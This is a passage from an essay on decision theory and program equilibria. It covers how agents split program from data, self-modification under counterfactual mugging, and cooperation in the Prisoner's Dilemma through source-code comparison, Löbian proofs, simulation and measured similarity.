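If an agent's possible outputs include "become program T", we can ask whether it would replace its split between program and data with another. Whether it would replace its prior depends on which prior it starts with. In counterfactual mugging, an agent with the even prior expects $5,050 if it keeps that prior and $100 if it becomes certain of heads, so it keeps the even prior. An agent already certain of heads expects $100 if it stays certain and $0 if it switches to the even prior, because it would then pay, so it also keeps its prior. Reflection therefore doesn't select one prior over the other.

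Before the predictor copies Dai's agent, the agent prefers to treat the number as an input, since this pays each copy $10 instead of $5. If the copying has already happened and both numbers are in the code, whether copy 1 gains by changing this depends on whether it expects copy 2 to make the same change. If it assumes that copy 2 will keep choosing at random, either letter is worth $5, so it has no reason to change. If it expects copy 2 to change in the same way, changing is worth $10.

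With the prior and utility function fixed, giving an agent an extra input can't lower the value of its best available policy, because the agent can still choose a policy that ignores the input. Soares and Fallenstein similarly note that an agent that chooses policies can always act as an agent that conditions on its observations would, but the reverse isn't always true.

This favours treating as much as possible as data, within the limits of foresight and computation. But it can't settle the choice of prior, because an agent that treated its prior as data would still need another prior to compare policies for different priors.

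In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies whether agent designs "tile", meaning that an agent with the design would keep it if it could modify its own code. He argues that a desirable property usually can't tile on its own, so we typically have to examine the whole design. For a split between program and data, the whole design includes the agent's prior and how it works out what would follow from each change.

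The decision can also depend on when the agent considers the change. LessWrong's entry on *updateless decision theory* compares causal and evidential agents that can commit in advance to paying in counterfactual mugging. A causal agent commits if asked before the predictor scans it, because the scan will then include the commitment. If asked after the scan, it refuses, even if nobody has revealed how the coin landed. An evidential agent that expects the scan to match its choice commits at any time before it sees the result. Both agents may also pay after seeing heads if they think they could be the predictor's simulation.

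Soares and Fallenstein find that a causal agent able to modify itself at time t would make itself keep using the way of making suppositions it had at t. It would then do well against predictors who examine it later, but not against those who already have its code. In their blackmail case with stolen source code, such an agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse all demands. It treats the blackmailer's prediction as independent of the modification, and reasons that if the virus arrives anyway, refusing will cost $50 million more than paying.

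## When two agents count as running the same program

In 2009, Yudkowsky asked for a case in which an agent needs to know which program it is, and a commenter offered a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between players who are not quite identical. We can make this definite by having both players run the same procedure P on different data, D1 for Player 1 and D2 for Player 2. Each player's data contain its role and its aim. Player 1 aims to earn money for a hospital, and Player 2 aims to earn money for a school. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier dilemma, with the hospital's listed first in each cell.

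| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the program is P alone, and its output doesn't vary with the data, the same output determines both players' moves. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so P should cooperate. If the program is P together with its data, the players are running different programs, and this argument for cooperating no longer applies. Player 1 then treats player 2's move as fixed and defects, as a causal agent does against its own copy.

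We could also treat the role and aim as inputs. P would then choose among four policies.

| Output on D1 | Output on D2 | Hospital gets | School gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| defect | cooperate | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This doesn't guarantee cooperation either. When P runs on D1, it ranks the policies by what the hospital gets and picks "defect on D1, cooperate on D2". When it runs on D2, it picks the reverse. Each player then follows the policy it picked, so both defect. To cooperate, P has to rank the policies without favouring the aim in its own data, for instance by the average of the two players' payoffs. Dai's two copies avoided this problem because they always received the same payoff.

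The three answers to Hanson lead to different advice here. A designer who builds both players can make P rank policies by the average, but two separate designers would face the dilemma themselves. On Yudkowsky's view, player 1 should work out what its own output implies about player 2's. If P uses only the numbers in the payoff table, not the names of the charities, player 1 can prove that P returns the same move on D1 and D2, and should cooperate whether we count one program or two. If P treats schools and hospitals differently, there may be no such proof. The rule that a program is whatever the agent controls and can hold constant seems to select P, since only the data vary between the players. But this rule runs into the circularity described earlier, because player 1 has no causal control over the P in the other machine.

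A partial match between the players can be enough for cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider an opponent that makes the agent's own move 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. If the agent supposes that this link holds whichever move it makes, it can calculate

```
cooperate:   0.8 × 2  +  0.2 × 0  =  1.6
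defect:      0.8 × 1  +  0.2 × 3  =  1.4
```

With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. The 80% is an assumption, however, and Soares and Fallenstein expect partial links like this one to be harder to find than perfect copies.

The argument for cooperating with a similar player is older than these theories. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a version from the 1980s by J. V. Howard. It compares two rational players to two good students who are given the same arithmetic problem and must reach the same answer. The paper also quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who objected that a player needs to cope with opponents who reason differently. Binmore suggested that if we model players as machines, they could exchange the numbers that encode their programs before playing. Each player could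 then examine the other's program instead of assuming that the two are similar.

### Comparing source code

In a *program game*, each player submits a program to play on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines each program as taking the source code of the opponent's program as input and returning an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player can do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

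Howard and the economist Preston McAfee both described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz returned to it in 2004. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot:

```
def clique_bot(opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == my_text:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

The recursion theorem lets the program obtain its own text. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can produce every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to by punishing it.

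CliqueBot doesn't work well between near-copies. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both players will defect if one player's code has an added comment, or if one version is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Moving a constant has the same effect. Suppose one player moves the word "cooperate" from the code to a settings file, so that the third line becomes `return settings["reply"]`. The new version still cooperates with its exact copies and defects against everything else. But its text has changed, so when it plays the old version, both defect and get 1 instead of 2. The player could make the new version return the same move as the old one on every input by leaving the old text in `my_text`. That would be worse for the player, because the new version would cooperate with the old one, while the old version would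 defect because the new version's text doesn't match its own.

The rules of the game also have to specify whether the exchanged text includes the settings file, because CliqueBot's choice depends on whether the settings count as part of the program. If the text leaves them out, a player can submit the new code with "defect" in its settings. An opponent with the same code and "cooperate" in its settings finds a match and cooperates, so the first player gets 3. If the text includes the settings, this trick fails, but P with D1 and P with D2 then have different texts and defect against each other.

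Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general result about games in which programs may receive only partial information about their opponents. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, anything that program might observe, and any move, there is a program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move given that observation. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Both players would have undetectable deviations if every program came with a hidden settings file that could override its move.

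### Cooperation by proof

A program can reason about what its opponent will do instead of comparing texts. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This isn't obvious, because each seems to wait for a proof about the other, which suggests that both searches fail and both players defect. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

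1. By the definition of FairBot, Peano arithmetic proves that if A is provable then B is true, and that if B is provable then A is true.
2. It therefore also proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both players cooperate.

This proof does not use the fact that the players have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues note that the FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems. The proof still works if both systems prove everything that some common system proves, Löb's theorem applies to the common system, and the common system can prove that both systems prove everything it does.

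A search through all possible proofs may never end, so FairBot isn't yet an ordinary program. Critch's version stops after checking every proof of up to k characters. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots still cooperate if k is large enough. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict whether they would cooperate, and that without a hint, all of them got it wrong at first. His theorem also covers two different programs, if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and if each program's limit on proof length grows fast enough with the length of its opponent's source code.

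Someone has to choose the proof system, the encoding of programs as numbers, and the limit k in advance. Moving a constant to a settings file usually makes little difference because it adds only a few steps to the proof. Near the limit, though, those steps can change the outcome, and a player could write a program so long or obscure that no proof about it fits within the limit. A larger limit can reduce this problem but not remove it, since no general method recognises equivalent programs. FairBot also needs all the text that affects its opponent's move. If the settings file is missing, FairBot can't prove what the setting will return, so it defects. Defecting is safer than CliqueBot's response but still loses the gains from cooperation.

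Duclaux and colleagues show that the outcome of a game between two agents can depend on the details of the proof system. They match the bounded FairBot, which they call DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Earlier researchers had left the outcome of this match open.

1. Exchanging the two actions everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot.
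2. The proof system treats the symbols for the two actions alike, so the same exchange turns any proof into another proof of the same length.
3. If both programs have the same limit, they must therefore make opposite moves against each other.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues had to include one axiom in two versions, one for each order of the actions, to make step 2 work. A proof system that encoded the actions less symmetrically would need a separate argument.

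Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes a variant that is closer to Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof assumes the program's own output and derives its opponent's. Applied to P, this variant would let player 1 cooperate if it could prove that if P cooperates on D1, then P also cooperates on D2. Player 1 wouldn't have to decide whether the two players are the same program, but it would need both players' complete code and data.

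### Cooperation by simulation

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice. A program can instead run its opponent and copy the result. If two programs both do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever returns a move. Oesterheld's solution, which he proposed in 2019, is to end the chain at random:

```
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
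        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return opponent(grounded_fair_bot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. The last run returns "cooperate", and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate.

A player who submits a program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. A player who cooperates gets 2, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 1/2. With the slightly different payoffs in Oesterheld's note, the limit on ε is 2/3.

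The players need an interpreter that can run both programs, a source of randomness, and a rule for programs that never stop. They don't need to agree on how to write a program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a simulation treats two programs the same if they act the same. It therefore doesn't matter whether a constant is in the code or in a settings file, provided the simulation loads the same settings file the opponent will use in the real game.

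Oesterheld also proves that FairBot, the grounded version and two other proof-based programs all cooperate with one another under mild conditions. CliqueBot defects against all of them, and they defect against it. FairBot searches for proofs while the grounded version runs simulations, so it would be strange to call them the same program. Programs that can read each other's code therefore don't need to be the same program to cooperate.

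Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, then with ε = 0.1 each run starts 1.8 more on average, and Cooper and colleagues' calculations imply that the process stops only about 11% of the time. They solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence. Each program uses the sequence to set how many rounds of simulation it runs, and passes the others a shortened sequence so that they run fewer. The process then stops with probability 1, and these programs can support any achievable combination of payoffs in which every player gets more than the minimum the others could hold it to.

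Without shared randomness, simulation supports fewer outcomes than comparing program texts, as CliqueBot does. In one example, three pirates would each get 10 gold pieces by cooperating. Programs that compare texts can sustain this cooperation, but simulation-based programs can't, because a pirate can defect at random and the others' simulations will often miss it.

The version with shared randomness also brings back a small dependence on how the code is written. Each program has private random numbers too, and the others may need to punish an opponent whose move depends on its private numbers. By Rice's theorem, no general method can detect whether a move depends on them, so Cooper and colleagues check whether the program reads them at all. This check distinguishes a program that reads a private number and ignores it from one that never reads it, even though the two behave identically.

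### Cooperation by measured similarity

Players may know that they are similar without having each other's source code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies games in which each program receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are. In the paper's main example, each player submits a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

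If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both players cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.75, which creates a gap of 0.25. Player 1 now cooperates only if its random number is at most 0.5, and player 2 only if its own is at most 0.75. In the payoff table above, a player gets 2 when the opponent cooperates, plus 1 when it defects itself, so player 1's average payoff is

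```
2 × 0.75  +  1 × 0.5  =  2
```

This is no better than before, so player 1 has no reason to lower its threshold. In the example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an opponent's cooperation is worth 3, and the same change reduces player 1's payoff from 3 to 2.75.

The rules have to specify how to measure the difference between two programs, and an odd measure can support unequal outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a measure that supports an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only two thirds of the time. With our payoffs, player 1 would average about 1.33 and player 2 about 2.33. The measure assigns a difference of 0 to these two unlike programs, but 1 to two copies of player 1's program. They exclude such cases by requiring, among other things, that copies receive the lowest differences. Under these requirements, in games like the Prisoner's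 Dilemma, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

Even a sensible measure can depend on the split. Suppose player 2 stores its threshold of 1 as a base of 0.75 plus a margin of 0.25, and the measure compares only the numbers labeled as a base or threshold. The measured gap between player 2 and a player that stores its threshold directly as 1 would be 0.25, although both would cooperate in exactly the same cases. In their experiments with neural networks, Oesterheld and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both networks the same sample of inputs and averaging the distance between their outputs.

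These experiments used a more complicated version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation yields −1 and mutual defection −5. When networks with random starting values took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting. Researchers then added an earlier stage of training, in which the networks learned to do well against both copies of themselves and random opponents. With this added stage, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks thus learned to use a measure of similarity that they had no part in choosing.

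Comparing outputs still requires a choice of test inputs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player whose opponent sees its program's behaviour only on certain inputs can defect undetected on all the others. With the charities, the tester also has to decide whether the aim is one of the inputs. The two copies of P give the same outputs if the tester gives them the same aim, but their outputs may differ if each copy keeps the aim in its own data. A purely behavioural measure therefore still needs a line between a player's program and its input.

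### What the rules of a program game supply

The rules of a program game specify a language, which determines what each text does when it runs. They also specify an interface, which determines what text each player must submit, what input the program receives, and which outputs count as moves. Duclaux and colleagues' definition also lists the admissible programs, all of which must stop and return a move against one another. Under these rules, FairBot and its relatives can cooperate without anyone deciding which part of a submitted text is the program.

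The rules also make the people who submit the programs the ones who choose. Oesterheld and colleagues say they take these people's position to avoid the philosophical problem an agent faces. If one person submits a different text, the opponent's program reads a different text and may return a different move. This effect is causal, so a causal decision theorist can recommend submitting FairBot against another FairBot without supposing that a fixed computation returns a different output.

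Most agents who wonder whether they resemble each other are not in this position. Two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma have no source texts to exchange, and no rule specifies which of their memories and habits those texts would have to include. Artificial agents do have source code, but they may not know each other's, and a player who receives its opponent's code may not know what other data will affect the opponent's move. If P runs on D1 and D2 in separate rooms, neither player's move responds to anything the other does. A causal theorist would again advise both to defect, while a functional decision theorist would have to decide whether player 1 should suppose that P's output differs on every input or only on D1.
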